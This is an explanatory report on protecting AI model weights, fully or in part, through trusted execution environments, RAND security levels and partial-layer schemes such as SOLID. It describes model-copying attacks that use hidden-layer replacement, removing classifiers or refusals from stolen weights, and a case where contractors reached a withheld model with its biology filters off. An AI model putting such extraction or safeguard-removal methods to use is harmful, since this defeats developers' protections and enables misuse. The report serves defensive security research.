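# Securing a whole AI model or only part of it, and when full protection is worth its cost

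## What it means to secure a model wholly or in part

A large language model is a program that produces text by doing arithmetic with billions of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which is expensive, and they account for most of the difference in quality between models. Anyone who has all the weights can run the model, retrain it or train away its safeguards, and the developer cannot take the copy back. Developers of the most capable models therefore tend to keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model's output.

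In this literature, securing a model means keeping its weights unreadable to whoever controls the hardware. Some customers cannot send their data to a developer's servers because law or policy keeps it inside their own buildings. To serve them, the developer has to send the model to the customer's machines and decide how much of it the customer may read. The developer can hide every weight, the weights of a few layers, or only a part that it trained separately for that purpose.

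Weights get this attention because they cost so little to misuse once stolen. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and estimates that running a model costs under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one). Besides the computing power to run the model, a thief needs only the architecture (the layout of the network), which may be possible to work out from the weights. Developers can also lock weights up. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) contrasts them with the know-how behind better training, which is held in source code, documents and people's heads, and which someone can give away in a short conversation.

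### From weights to outputs

A language model cuts its input into tokens and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has its own weights, takes the vectors from the layer before and passes on altered ones. With L layers the whole model is

f(X) = φ_L( … φ_2( φ_1(X) ) … )

where X is a table with one row per token and φ_i is the i-th layer. Researchers call the layers nearest the input "bottom" or "shallow" and those nearest the output "top" or "deep". After the last layer, a final step converts the vectors into logits, one score for every token that could come next. The program picks a token using those scores, adds it to the text and runs the stack again.

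Someone who can read a model's weights has white-box access, while someone who can only send inputs and see the outputs has black-box access. How much black-box access reveals depends on whether the developer returns only the finished text or also the logits, which give someone trying to copy the model far more information.

On an ordinary server, the customer has white-box access even if the developer encrypted the file, because the machine must decrypt the weights to use them. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) lists the parties that can then read the weights: the host operating system, the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines), another tenant on the same machine, or someone with physical access to it. The same parties can also read the prompts and answers.

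### Why customers want the model on their own machines

The standard example is a hospital. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) write in *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment* that strict regulations prohibit healthcare organisations from uploading sensitive data to outside services. This roughly holds in the strictest cases, but it is too broad as a general statement because many hospitals buy cloud services under contract. Hecht, in *NVIDIA Brings Agentic AI Reasoning to Enterprises With Google Cloud*, adds financial transactions and classified government information as other examples of sensitive data.

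A market for this already exists. Shirodkar (2025), a Google executive, announced that the company would bring its Gemini models to customers' premises on NVIDIA hardware. A year later Sambi (2026), in *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud*, described two versions of the product. One runs on machines that Google supplies and is fully disconnected from outside networks, and the other runs on the customer's own hardware and is connected. Legal requirements are only one reason to run a model locally. Samsung SDS, whose chief executive Sambi quotes, runs Gemini locally on factory sensor data, partly to avoid the delay of sending data to the cloud and partly to keep its intellectual property in-house.

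Many of these customers also want to customise the model by training it further on their own records or tasks. A developer can offer this over the internet, but the customer must then upload data it has promised to keep in-house. With open-weight models such as Meta's Llama series, the customer can download the weights and train the model without uploading its data, but the developer gives away the weights it wanted to protect. Partial protection is a compromise in which the customer retrains the layers it can read and leaves the hidden ones unchanged.

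### Trusted execution environments and attestation

A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is an area that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. Asad and Grunseid, who work for a confidential-computing company, write that current TEE hardware encrypts the protected memory with keys that the host operating system never holds, detects tampering with that memory, and can sign a statement, called an attestation, of what software it loaded.

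Suppose a developer sends encrypted model weights to a server owned by a hospital. When the server starts, its processor takes a cryptographic fingerprint of the software in the protected area and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The developer remotely checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the software it approved. It sends the decryption key to the protected area only if the signature is valid and the fingerprints match. If a hospital administrator had altered the software to write the weights to disk, the fingerprints would differ and the developer would withhold the key.

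Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), so a TEE that covers only the central processor suits them poorly. In much of the earlier research, as *TZ-LLM* (2025) recounts, the TEE had no accelerator, and a model inside it had to run on the central processor alone. Partial protection grew out of that constraint. It keeps the sensitive piece of the model in the TEE and lets a fast GPU outside do most of the arithmetic. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) still calls this the mainstream approach. GPU confidential computing eases the constraint by extending protection to the GPU. In the set-up that Asad and Grunseid tested, Intel's technology protects the processor side, NVIDIA's protects the GPUs, and the hardware encrypts the traffic between them.

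### One model, five degrees of protection

Llama2-70B, an open-weight model and the largest that Huang and colleagues test, has 80 layers, so it clearly illustrates the range of choices about how much of a model to secure.

| Hidden layers | Readable layers | Share of layers hidden | Name in the literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1–80 | 0% | No shield, white-box |
| 80 | 1–79 | 1.25% | DarkneTZ |
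| 1–2 | 3–80 | 2.5% | SOLID |
| 7–80 | 1–6 | 92.5% | SAP |
| 1–80 | None | 100% | Fully secured, black-box |

Huang and colleagues propose SOLID and compare it with the other schemes. (Their text at one point gives SOLID's share on this model as 1.25%, but their table gives 2.5%, which matches two layers out of eighty.) SAP (Split-and-Privatize) keeps its hidden layers with the vendor, so hiding a layer does not always mean putting it in a TEE on the customer's premises.

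Unlike a fully sealed model, a partly sealed one has a boundary between its layers, and the position of the hidden layers determines what crosses it. If the first two layers are hidden, the TEE runs the customer's prompt through them and writes the resulting vectors to ordinary memory, and the GPU then runs layers 3 to 80. If only the last layer is hidden, the GPU runs the first 79 layers outside the TEE and passes the resulting vectors into it for the final one. In both cases, the machine's owner can read the exposed weights and record the vectors that cross the boundary.

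A developer can hide whole layers, individual weights or only certain operations. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *No Privacy Left Outside*, sorted earlier schemes into five kinds. Three hide layers, either the deep ones, the shallow ones, or some in the middle chosen at random. A fourth hides the individual weights of largest magnitude, wherever they are in the model. The fifth keeps only the non-linear operations in the TEE, disguises the remaining weights mathematically and places them outside. All five divide a model that has already been trained. Zhang and colleagues instead propose separating the parts before training on private data. The developer takes a public model as the exposed part and trains small private pieces to go with it, so the exposed weights are never trained on private data.

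### Copying a model through its outputs

Even when a model's weights are hidden, customers can learn from its outputs. In a distillation attack, the attacker sends the model many questions, records the answers and trains another model to give the same ones. The copy can be an adequate substitute even if its weights differ from the original's.

An attacker has a head start against a partly hidden model because some of its layers are readable. Huang and colleagues assume the attacker knows the architecture of the hidden layers but not their weights. The attacker keeps the readable layers, replaces the hidden ones with randomly initialized layers of the same shape, and then trains. The researchers test three kinds of training: adjusting the whole model to match the original's answers, adjusting only the replacement layers to match those answers, and training the replacement layers alone on the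 vectors recorded at the border between the hidden and readable layers.

They score the outcome with the distillation ratio. If I is the set of hidden layers,

R(I) = (expected score of the copy) / (expected score of the original)

on the same benchmark, and a lower value means better protection. The ratio has a floor that is easy to overlook. On a four-option multiple-choice test, a copy that has learned nothing still gets about 25% by guessing, so if the original scores 60% the ratio is about 0.42. On a test that asks for a written answer, the same useless copy scores close to zero. An average over both sorts of test will therefore sit well above zero even when the attack has failed outright.

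Protecting a model's outputs requires different tools from protecting its weights. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) notes that the leading companies already restrict outsiders to black-box access but remain open to distillation. It proposes changing how the model picks its tokens so that the text makes poor training material, which doesn't involve a TEE. RAND draws the boundary slightly differently. It counts distillation as a way of stealing a model, since the thief ends up with something that mimics the weights, but leaves misuse of a legitimate interface out of its scope. Someone who asks a model for help with a crime attacks neither the weights nor the developer's investment, and even perfect protection of the weights would not block the request.

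### Three things that "fully secured" can mean

The phrase covers three arrangements that protect against rather different people.

A developer can host the model itself and let customers use it through an interface. The weights never reach the customer's network, so neither the customer nor an intruder there can read them. Attackers can still steal the weights from the developer. RAND lists 38 routes to a model's weights, including bribed staff, compromised suppliers and armed break-ins, and this arrangement closes few of them. Distillation also remains possible, although the developer can monitor queries and close suspicious accounts. The arrangement does not work for the hospital, because its data would have to leave the building.

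A developer can instead seal the whole model in a TEE on the customer's machine, as Hecht describes for Gemini on NVIDIA's hardware. The customer's data stays on that machine, and its administrators can run the model without reading it. But the developer then depends on the chip to resist an owner who has unlimited time to attack it, and there are known attacks on TEEs. The developer may also be unable to monitor queries. If the machine has no outside connection, the developer won't notice fifty thousand oddly systematic questions, so the sealed software would have to limit or log them.

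The third option is not to release the model at all. Outsiders then have no outputs to distil and no interface to misuse, so the remaining risk is theft from the developer's own systems. This is the only one of the three options that protects outputs as well as weights, but it means customers can't use the model.

In what follows, "fully secured" refers to the model sealed on the customer's machine unless the text says otherwise.

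### Where the "extreme" baseline comes from

Nearly all research papers on partial protection measure their schemes against a fully hidden model. Zhang and colleagues define this black-box baseline as a TEE that holds the entire network and returns only a prediction label, and they call it the "upper bound" on the security that any partial scheme can offer. The opposite extreme is a model with no shield. Among all ways of splitting a model, they look for the one with the least overhead whose security risk lies within a chosen margin of the black-box case. *TEESlice* (2024) uses the same two extremes, and *TransLinkGuard* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) also takes black-box security as the standard to reach.

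Huang and colleagues apply the idea to large language models. Their fully secured baseline "represents the extreme, securing all layers for maximal security", and they mainly ask how small the hidden set I can be while R(I) stays close to the ratio for a model with every layer hidden. For this baseline they cite *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (Eiras, Petrov and colleagues, 2024). The citation fits only loosely, because that paper is a defence of open-source AI and its relevant part is a scale of openness, not a security scheme. On that scale, a component is "fully closed" if the public cannot reach it in any form and "semi-open" if it is available through an interface. A black box that answers queries is therefore semi-open on Eiras and colleagues' scale, but Huang and colleagues call it fully secured and use "semi-open" for a model with some of its layers exposed.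 Their baseline is much closer in substance to Zhang and colleagues' definition.

The two baselines still differ. Zhang and colleagues studied image classifiers that return one label per picture. Their black-box attacker starts from a public pre-trained model and makes queries numbering less than 1% of the size of the training data. Huang and colleagues studied models that return text. Their attacker knows the architecture but has to train all the hidden layers from random weights. For the fully secured model, that means training all 80 layers on a main attack set of 51,000 examples. Eiras and colleagues put ordinary pre-training at trillions of tokens, so that attacker is unlikely to get far. A real attacker would more likely start from somebody else's open-weight model. A partial scheme that matches full protection by Huang and colleagues' standard therefore matches it against an attacker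 who doesn't do this.

Both papers also assume that the secure hardware keeps its contents hidden. Zhang and colleagues set aside attacks that leak secrets from TEEs, and state that they do not aim to stop all leakage through the labels. Huang and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot see the parameters. Their upper bound therefore applies to what hiding weights can achieve when the model still answers queries and the hardware works as intended.

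## The case for securing the whole model

The argument for hiding every weight starts from the claim that nobody can undo the theft of a model. Anyone with the weights can also run the model without its safeguards. Nobody can reliably identify which part of a trained model makes it valuable, so a developer that hides only one part may choose the wrong one. More valuable models also attract more capable thieves. A developer with a very valuable model should therefore hide all of it.

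These claims come from people with different concerns. RAND and the AI developers who write about theft are mostly concerned with spies and criminals, rather than a customer who has a model they can partly read. The claim about where a model's value lies comes from Zhang and colleagues, who thought sealing the whole model was too slow for phones and other small devices, so they designed a partial scheme instead. They support that step of the argument but disagree that the whole model should be sealed, at least on the hardware they studied.

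### A stolen copy cannot be recalled

RAND counts one or two irreversible leaks of leading models so far, depending on how one judges the second case. It cites press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024.

Stolen access is a much smaller problem than stolen weights because the developer can cut it off. In spring 2026, a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets a program send queries to a model. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, they used it to reach models outside their assigned work, including Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release. The model was exposed for about two weeks without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Nobody took any weights, and Anthropic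 contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. Anthropic could not have cut the contractors off if they had copied the weights.

The commercial loss can also be total. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) points out that for many providers the trained model is the entire product. A competitor who obtains it can serve it at negligible extra cost.

Theft is irreversible for every model, but this matters far more for some models than for others. Developers replace their best models often, so a rival with last year's weights may have little to sell, which weakens the case for security where the worry is lost revenue. Newer models do much less to reduce the danger from a stolen one, because a model that can help someone build a weapon can still do so after a better model comes out. RAND also acknowledges that securing particular copies of a model has no value once its developer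 has published it openly.

### Safeguards that a thief never has to remove

Developers train some safeguards into the weights, such as a tendency to refuse certain requests, but a thief can train these away. Other safeguards are separate programs, called classifiers, that check prompts and answers and block the dangerous ones. A thief who takes only the weights can run the model without the classifiers.

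According to rud.is (2026), a blog that covers security, Anthropic's 2026 models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights, but Fable 5 runs with broader blocking classifiers. Anthropic offers Fable 5 generally and Mythos 5 by invitation. Anyone who stole the weights of the public model would therefore have the restricted one.

Partial protection has a version of this problem, which researchers mostly overlook. SOLID, Huang and colleagues' scheme, hides only the first layers, so the customer's own GPU produces the final answer. A classifier inside the TEE could inspect the prompts but would never see the answers. The scheme is designed to let the customer retrain the readable layers, and the customer could use the same access to weaken the model's refusals. Huang and colleagues measure how well an attacker can copy the model, but their ratio does not capture misuse of the original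 by the customer who already has it. A scheme that hides the last layers instead does better here, because the TEE produces the answers and a classifier inside it could check them.

People already use prompts known as jailbreaks to get round safeguards through ordinary interfaces, but a developer can respond to these. In 2024 Anthropic described plans to detect new jailbreaks after the fact, patch them quickly and retrain its classifiers, and RAND's recommendations include suspending accounts used for severe attempts. A developer cannot apply these measures to a stolen copy, so theft makes misuse harder to stop. A sealed model on a disconnected machine is an intermediate case, because its classifiers still run but the developer cannot see what they catch.

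### Which part carries the value

This is probably the weakest step in the argument, and it is the one that separates full sealing from partial protection.

Zhang and colleagues explain why the valuable part of a model is hard to find. The schemes they reviewed divide a model only after training, which has by then adjusted weights throughout the network, so private information may be spread across all of them. The division that was secure enough with the least computation also varied between models and datasets, so a developer would have to search for it each time, and the search itself takes a lot of computation. Their attacks on the existing schemes worked nearly as well as attacks on an unprotected model. These findings come from image classifiers, which are far smaller than today's language models, so they are better evidence that the valuable part is generally hard to find than of where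 it lies in any language model.

RAND considers how much of a model a thief would need to steal. Each weight is a number, and a copy that stores it in only four bits still performs decently, so a thief could use a much smaller file than the original. Many models also use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only some sections process each token, and RAND suggests that a quarter of such a model's weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. It doubts that 1% would be useful, but expects that this view might change.

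That last figure does not show whether partial protection works. A thief with 1% of a model lacks nearly all of it, while a developer using partial protection might hide only 1% from a customer who has the rest. The rest may not work without the hidden part, and whether the customer could replace that part is an empirical question that RAND did not study.

The best objection to securing the whole model is that a developer can design it so that they know which parts are valuable. In TEESlice, Zhang and colleagues expose only a public model and confine private data to small added pieces. In their tests, this was as secure as sealing the whole network, with less than a tenth of the overhead of earlier partial schemes and no loss of accuracy.

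That answer is convincing for a company that adapts a public model to hospital records. It is much weaker for a frontier model (one at or near the limit of current capabilities), because the developer did nearly all the training itself, so most of the model is private and there is no public part of comparable quality to expose. The case for full sealing is therefore strongest when the developer built the model from scratch and poor when it only added to somebody else's.

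### RAND's attackers and security levels

How much protection a model needs depends on who might try to steal it. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defines a security level to match each.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks (OC1) | Access controls, multifactor login, best-effort encryption of weights |
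| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts (OC2) | Weights kept on servers only, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders (OC3) | No direct reading of weights, even by authorised staff |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state institutions (OC4) | Confidential computing, hardware limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | Complete isolation, or sealed devices built for the purpose |

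RAND interviewed experts from government, industry and the AI companies, and asked them to estimate how likely each class of attacker, from OC1 (the weakest) to OC5, was to succeed with each of 38 methods. A score of 1 means a chance of at most 20%, and a score of 5 means more than 80%. Bribing staff scores 1 for OC1 and OC2, 4 for OC3 and OC4, and 5 for OC5. Getting a spy hired scores 1 up to OC3 and rises to 3 at OC4. RAND assigned each defence to the lowest security level (SL) whose attackers scored above 1 on the method it counters, so defences against bribery begin at SL3 and defences against planted employees begin at SL4.

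Each level includes the measures of the levels below it, and many of these measures are meant to slow copying. One option at SL3 lets researchers run any code next to the weights but caps what can leave the server at 400 kilobytes an hour. That is about 3.5 gigabytes a year, so a one-terabyte model would take about 285 years to leak out. RAND advises assuming that a thief needs only a tenth of the file or less, and copying a tenth would still take nearly 30 years. At SL4, the hardware itself must limit the flow across every connection.

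SL4 also calls for confidential computing, with conditions that matter for on-premises sale. The TEE must withstand physical attack. It may run only audited code that the developer has signed, and that code may output only the model's response.

RAND gives two ways to store weights at SL5. One is a network with no outside connections. Very little data may leave it, and only after several people approve. The other is a new kind of device modelled on hardware security modules, the tamper-resistant boxes that protect highly sensitive cryptographic keys. The device would hold all the weights, support only running and fine-tuning the model, and have no function for exporting the weights. RAND expects every production deployment at SL5 to use such devices, including models on customers' premises. This is the strictest form of securing the whole model, and RAND knew of no existing implementation.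 SL5 also requires protection equivalent to what top-secret government information receives, and eight independent layers of security, each designed to hold if all the others fail. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" to achieve.

The table is best read as a summary of informed opinion. The experts agreed fairly well about SL1 and SL2 but much less about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Nearly all, however, agreed that confidential computing was an important next step for protecting weights.

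### What the strongest attackers do to the argument

Valuable models plausibly attract the most capable attackers. This is a problem for anyone who wants to seal a model on a customer's machine, because an OC5 attacker might defeat the seal.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes gaps in current hardware. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the GPU's memory isolation depends on a separate trusted execution environment in the central processor, and chip vendors don't promise to stop physical attacks. Current chips also don't prevent what the draft calls composition attacks, in which someone combines several individually authorised operations to extract data. Jain and colleagues add that GPU confidential computing controls who may read the GPU's main memory but leaves the weights there unencrypted, because decrypting them at every step would slow the model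 too much. An attacker who can probe the memory directly could therefore recover the weights.

Sealing the whole model is far better than leaving readable weights on a disk, because a thief must then open up the hardware, which most attackers cannot do. But hiding everything still does not make the model safe from attackers who can. If the most capable states want the model, each installation on a customer's premises gives them another target, in a building the developer does not guard. The developer then has more reason to keep the model on its own heavily protected systems, or not to offer it at all.

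Sealing a model's weights does not protect everything a rival wants. RAND has identified 44 ways to steal the methods behind a model, and if those methods leaked, the developer's lead could shrink even if no one touched the weights.

### Work towards level 5

The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues (March 2026) comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that includes security staff from AI companies. It aims to give leading developers the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to let them switch to it within six months of deciding to do so. Version 0.1 focuses on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

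The draft plans for an adversary equivalent to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure behind them. To defend against such an adversary, the developer would build a network with no outside connections. Inside it, "weight enclaves" would hold the systems that touch the weights directly. Each enclave would occupy a single building and run only code that the developer has tested and signed. A physical limit on outgoing bandwidth would make it impractical to remove the weights even if every other defence failed. Larger transfers would have to go on encrypted physical media, and the draft leaves open whether developers could still train a model across several sites under that rule.

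Thiergart and colleagues' design is mainly intended for a company close to automating its own AI research. They expect such a company to earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, which makes isolation easier to accept. The design covers training and internal use, so it does little for a hospital that wants to run a model on its own premises. Nevo proposes a national effort to reach the same level of security in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. He led the original RAND study, in which his team already expected that SL5 would need help from the national security community.

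### What developers commit to

Commitments in force are well below that. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could give novices serious help with known chemical or biological weapons, the company plans to maintain or improve its existing "ASL-3" protections. For models that could replace the rare experts needed to create novel weapons, it plans protections at least as strong, applied to more kinds of use. It recommends that the industry secure those same models, and models that could automate AI research, at a level "roughly in line with RAND SL4". Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally".

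Anthropic's ASL-3 standard is different from RAND's SL3, despite the similar names. Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025. That month it also broadened the standard's exclusions from "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. RAND, by contrast, treats insiders as a central concern of SL3. Anthropic had still planned substantial controls for ASL-3, including multi-person approval for access to the weights, access that expires, and fake weight files that raise an alarm when an intruder opens them. According to rud.is, as of August 2026 the company's offline monitoring did not yet cover all employees or all usage on sensitive computing clusters.

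Anthropic defends the gap by arguing that one company cannot close it. In explaining the 2026 rewrite of its policy, Anthropic said it had expected that it would be difficult or impossible to achieve strong protection against misuse by state-level actors alone, and had hoped that governments would help. The policy adds that if careful developers stopped to build defences while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. This may well be right about the industry as a whole, but it does not make any particular set of weights harder to steal. A company that accepts the premises about theft and attackers is, by its own account, running a risk it would prefer to see controlled.

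### Sealed models in customers' data centres

Google already sells one form of full protection, in which Gemini runs on customers' own premises and NVIDIA's confidential computing is meant to keep the model sealed. An arrangement of this kind uses one of the central tools of RAND's SL4 but does not reach that level. RAND requires the TEE to resist physical attack. GPUs failed that condition in 2024, and Thiergart and colleagues found in 2026 that physical attack was still excluded from the protection. This matters more on a customer's premises than in a guarded data centre, because the customer has the machine to itself. The seal should stop a curious administrator or ordinary malware, but it gives much less assurance against a well-equipped laboratory. A developer can partly make up for this by choosing customers such as hospitals, which have little reason to probe memory chips, though an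 intelligence service could still get into a hospital and do so.

A developer running its own service may not control the hardware either. Jain and colleagues point out that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral run models on rented hardware in other companies' data centres, where the owner controls the machines. They also write that most models in service run without confidential computing, which encrypts the traffic between processor and GPU. Earlier research that they cite reconstructed a neural network exactly by recording that traffic. CloakLM scatters and shuffles the weights in GPU memory so that a raw copy of the memory is hard to reassemble. The researchers describe their aim as "cost imposition, not secrecy", and the method fails against anyone who controls the host's operating system. A customer running the model on its own machines usually has that control, so for on-premises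 sale CloakLM could only supplement a TEE.

### Restricting who may use the model

A developer can also keep the weights private and limit who may query the model. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview after finding that it was much better than earlier models at attacking software. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could find and repair weaknesses in important software first. Anthropic made Fable 5, a model of the same class, generally available in June, once it had classifiers ready.

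Restricted release only works if the weights stay hidden. A customer who can read the weights could pass them on, and people who weren't invited could then run the model. Access restrictions can fail even when the weights are safe, as they did when contractors reached Mythos Preview, but Anthropic could reverse that failure.

Fortune (2026) reported that some analysts dismissed cautious releases of this kind as marketing. Outsiders can't easily tell caution from marketing, since a company gains attention by announcing that its product is too dangerous to sell. Most analysts nevertheless agreed that AI's hacking abilities had reached a dangerous tipping point. A more serious objection to restricting a model is that, according to Fortune, publicly available models could already carry out sophisticated attacks. If so, restricting one model probably gives defenders only a little more time.

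Anthropic keeps other models entirely to itself, including one described in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release, so its decision to withhold them is weak evidence that it considers them too dangerous.

A wider objection is that if every trustworthy developer sealed all its models, an organisation that needs weights it can inspect would be left with untrusted sources. Educated Guesswork (2026), a blog that published a working draft on AI security policy, argues that users need open-weight models from trusted developers as well as hosted ones, because a hosted model requires them to trust the provider with their data and a local model from an untrusted source may behave maliciously. A developer can largely meet this objection by publishing some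 models and sealing its most capable ones, since the argument from theft and dangerous capabilities supports sealing only those.

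## The case for securing a few chosen layers

RAND left open whether a customer who holds nearly all of a model could rebuild the small part that is missing. The case for securing only a few layers rests on experiments in which researchers tried to do this. They failed when the first layers were missing but largely succeeded when the last layers were. If the result holds for other models, a developer can put one or two layers in the TEE, leave the others where the customer can retrain them, and protect the model from copying about as well as if it had hidden every layer.

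The idea of securing only a few layers first appeared in a 2024 workshop paper by Huang et al. *Enhancing the Resilience of LLMs Against Grey-Box Extractions* reported that hiding a single layer of Llama2-7B protected it about as well as hiding all 32. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) extended the tests to five models in *Archilles’ Heel in Semi-open LLMs* and called their scheme SCARA. They renamed it SOLID in the version published in November 2025 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing.

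### How much protection is enough

Written out in full, the distillation ratio that Huang and colleagues use is

R(I) = E[ s( f(X; θ_FT(I, D)), Y ) ] / E[ s( f(X; θ), Y ) ]

Here f(X; θ) is the original model's answer to the input X, Y is the correct answer, and s is the scoring rule. The attacker gets the copy's weights, θ_FT(I, D), by training on a set of answers D after the developer hides the layers in I. The expectation for the copy is also taken over attack sets and random starting weights.

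With [L] standing for all L layers, the developer wants the smallest I for which

R(I) ≤ (1 + ε) R([L])

where ε is the tolerance. If a copy of the fully hidden model reaches 22.8% of the original's score and the tolerance is 5%, a partial scheme passes with a ratio of up to 23.9%. The standard is relative, so a scheme can also pass on a model that full hiding barely protects.

### What DarkneTZ and SAP were for

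The other methods compared with SOLID in these tests were designed to stop different attacks. *DarkneTZ* (Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2020) aimed to prevent membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular record, such as someone's photograph, was in a model's training data. Mo and colleagues studied image classifiers on phones and similar devices, whose TEEs had around 16 mebibytes of memory, so they had to choose which layers to put inside. Earlier work had found that a classifier's first layers learn general features, such as colours, while its last layers learn more about the specific task and retain more information about individual training examples. They therefore hid the last layers. With only the output layer hidden, the attack did no better than random guessing.

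*A Split-and-Privatize Framework for Large Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents SAP, a method meant to protect both a customer's text and a vendor's weights. The customer runs its text through the bottom layers, adds noise to the resulting vectors and sends them to the vendor, which runs the rest. Giving the customer more layers makes the text harder for the vendor to reconstruct, but it also exposes more of the vendor's weights. Shen and colleagues assume that both sides follow the procedure and only inspect what they receive, which rules out training a copy of the model. On a sentiment-classification dataset, they report a 62% improvement in their measure of privacy with a 1% loss of performance.

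Huang and colleagues adapted SAP and DarkneTZ as baselines for preventing copying. Their version of SAP, SAP-DP, also adds random noise to the logits. If DarkneTZ does badly in this comparison, that is evidence against hiding a language model's last layer to prevent copying, but it has little bearing on how well the original scheme served its intended purpose.

### Three ways to train the copy

Huang and colleagues call their three attacks FT-all, FT-closed and SEM. FT-all trains the whole copy on the original's answers, while FT-closed trains only the replacement layers on those answers. SEM uses the vectors that cross the boundary. An attacker using SEM against SOLID pairs each text with the vectors that leave the hidden layers. Against SAP-DP, the attacker pairs the vectors leaving the sixth layer, the last readable one, with the final logits.

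Half of the main attack set is practice questions for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and half is from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions. The researchers trained for three passes over the data when attacking Llama2-70B and five when attacking the smaller models. They ran the attack once on Llama2-70B and with three random seeds on each smaller model. They scored each copy on 16 benchmarks covering common sense, reading, factual knowledge, code, maths and general ability.

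### With the first layers missing, the copy can only guess

SOLID hides the first two layers of Llama2-70B and of Phi-2, and only the first layer of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B. The three smaller models have 32 layers each. These are the average distillation ratios under FT-all, in per cent:

| Model | SOLID | SAP-DP | Fully secured | DarkneTZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-70B | 21.9 | 21.8 | 22.8 | 77.9 |
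| Llama2-7B | 25.3 | 24.4 | 25.9 | 86.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 22.5 | 22.4 | 22.8 | 73.7 |
| Phi-2 | 23.9 | 22.3 | 22.4 | 88.9 |

Guessing would score roughly 22% on this mix of benchmarks. With the first two layers of Llama2-70B hidden, the copy scored 50.5% on PIQA, which has two options per question, and 23.2% on MMLU, which has four. The original scored 80.7% and 63.1%. The copy scored zero on the trivia questions, compared with 73% for the original, and 0.01% on maths word problems, compared with 53%.

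SOLID, SAP-DP and full hiding all reach the guessing floor on Llama2-70B. The differences between them are a point or less and probably noise, so SOLID's slightly lower ratio doesn't make it safer than hiding everything.

When DarkneTZ protected Llama2-70B, the attacker's copy kept 97% of the original's MMLU score and 80% of its maths score. With Llama2-7B, the copy reached 110% of the original's MMLU score, perhaps because half of the attack set was practice for that exam.

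DarkneTZ hides one layer of Llama2-70B and SOLID hides two, so the comparison is slightly unfair. Huang and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison, hiding two layers in each case. The ratio was 74.9% when they hid the last two and 21.7% when they hid the first two. This is the best evidence for SOLID, because the two versions differ only in which end of the model is hidden.

The other attacks did no better against SOLID on Llama2-70B. Its ratio was 22.6% under FT-closed and 22.4% under SEM, compared with 78.1% and 77.4% for DarkneTZ. The SEM result is surprising because the attacker can see exactly what the two hidden layers produce for any text and still can't train a working replacement. The weakness of the attack may explain this as much as the strength of the defence.

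On Llama2-7B, Huang and colleagues raised the attack set from 51,000 to 500,000 examples, adding conversations, maths problems and answers written by OpenAI's models. SOLID's ratio barely changed, from 25.3% to 25.8%, while DarkneTZ's rose from 86.5% to 96.9%. An attacker who lacks the last layer can evidently get a better copy with more queries, but more queries barely helped one who lacks the first layer at this scale, at least when starting from random weights.

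None of this protects against attacks that don't need a copy of the model. On Llama2-7B, a membership inference attack scored 72.3 against SOLID and 72.2 against SAP-DP, on a scale where 50 is chance. The best available defence brought the score down to 58.0. Huang and colleagues list this weakness among SOLID's limitations. A developer worried about what its model reveals about the training data would need an additional defence.

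### How far up the stack the protection reaches

To test how much a hidden layer's position matters, Huang and colleagues hid one layer of Llama2-7B at a time, trying every second layer, and ran FT-all against each version. The ratios below divide the copy's average score by the original's. The earlier ratios were calculated for each benchmark and then averaged, which gives figures about five points lower for this model.

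| Hidden layer of Llama2-7B | Distillation ratio |
|---|---|
| 1st | 30.8% |
| 15th | 31.9% |
| 17th | 36.9% |
| 21st | 51.0% |
| 25th | 68.9% |
| 31st | 86.2% |
| All 32 | 31.4% |

Hiding any one of the tested layers in roughly the first half of the model protects it as well as hiding every layer does. Beyond that, protection falls steadily as the hidden layer gets deeper. Huang and colleagues use the term "transition layer" for the point where protection starts to fall.

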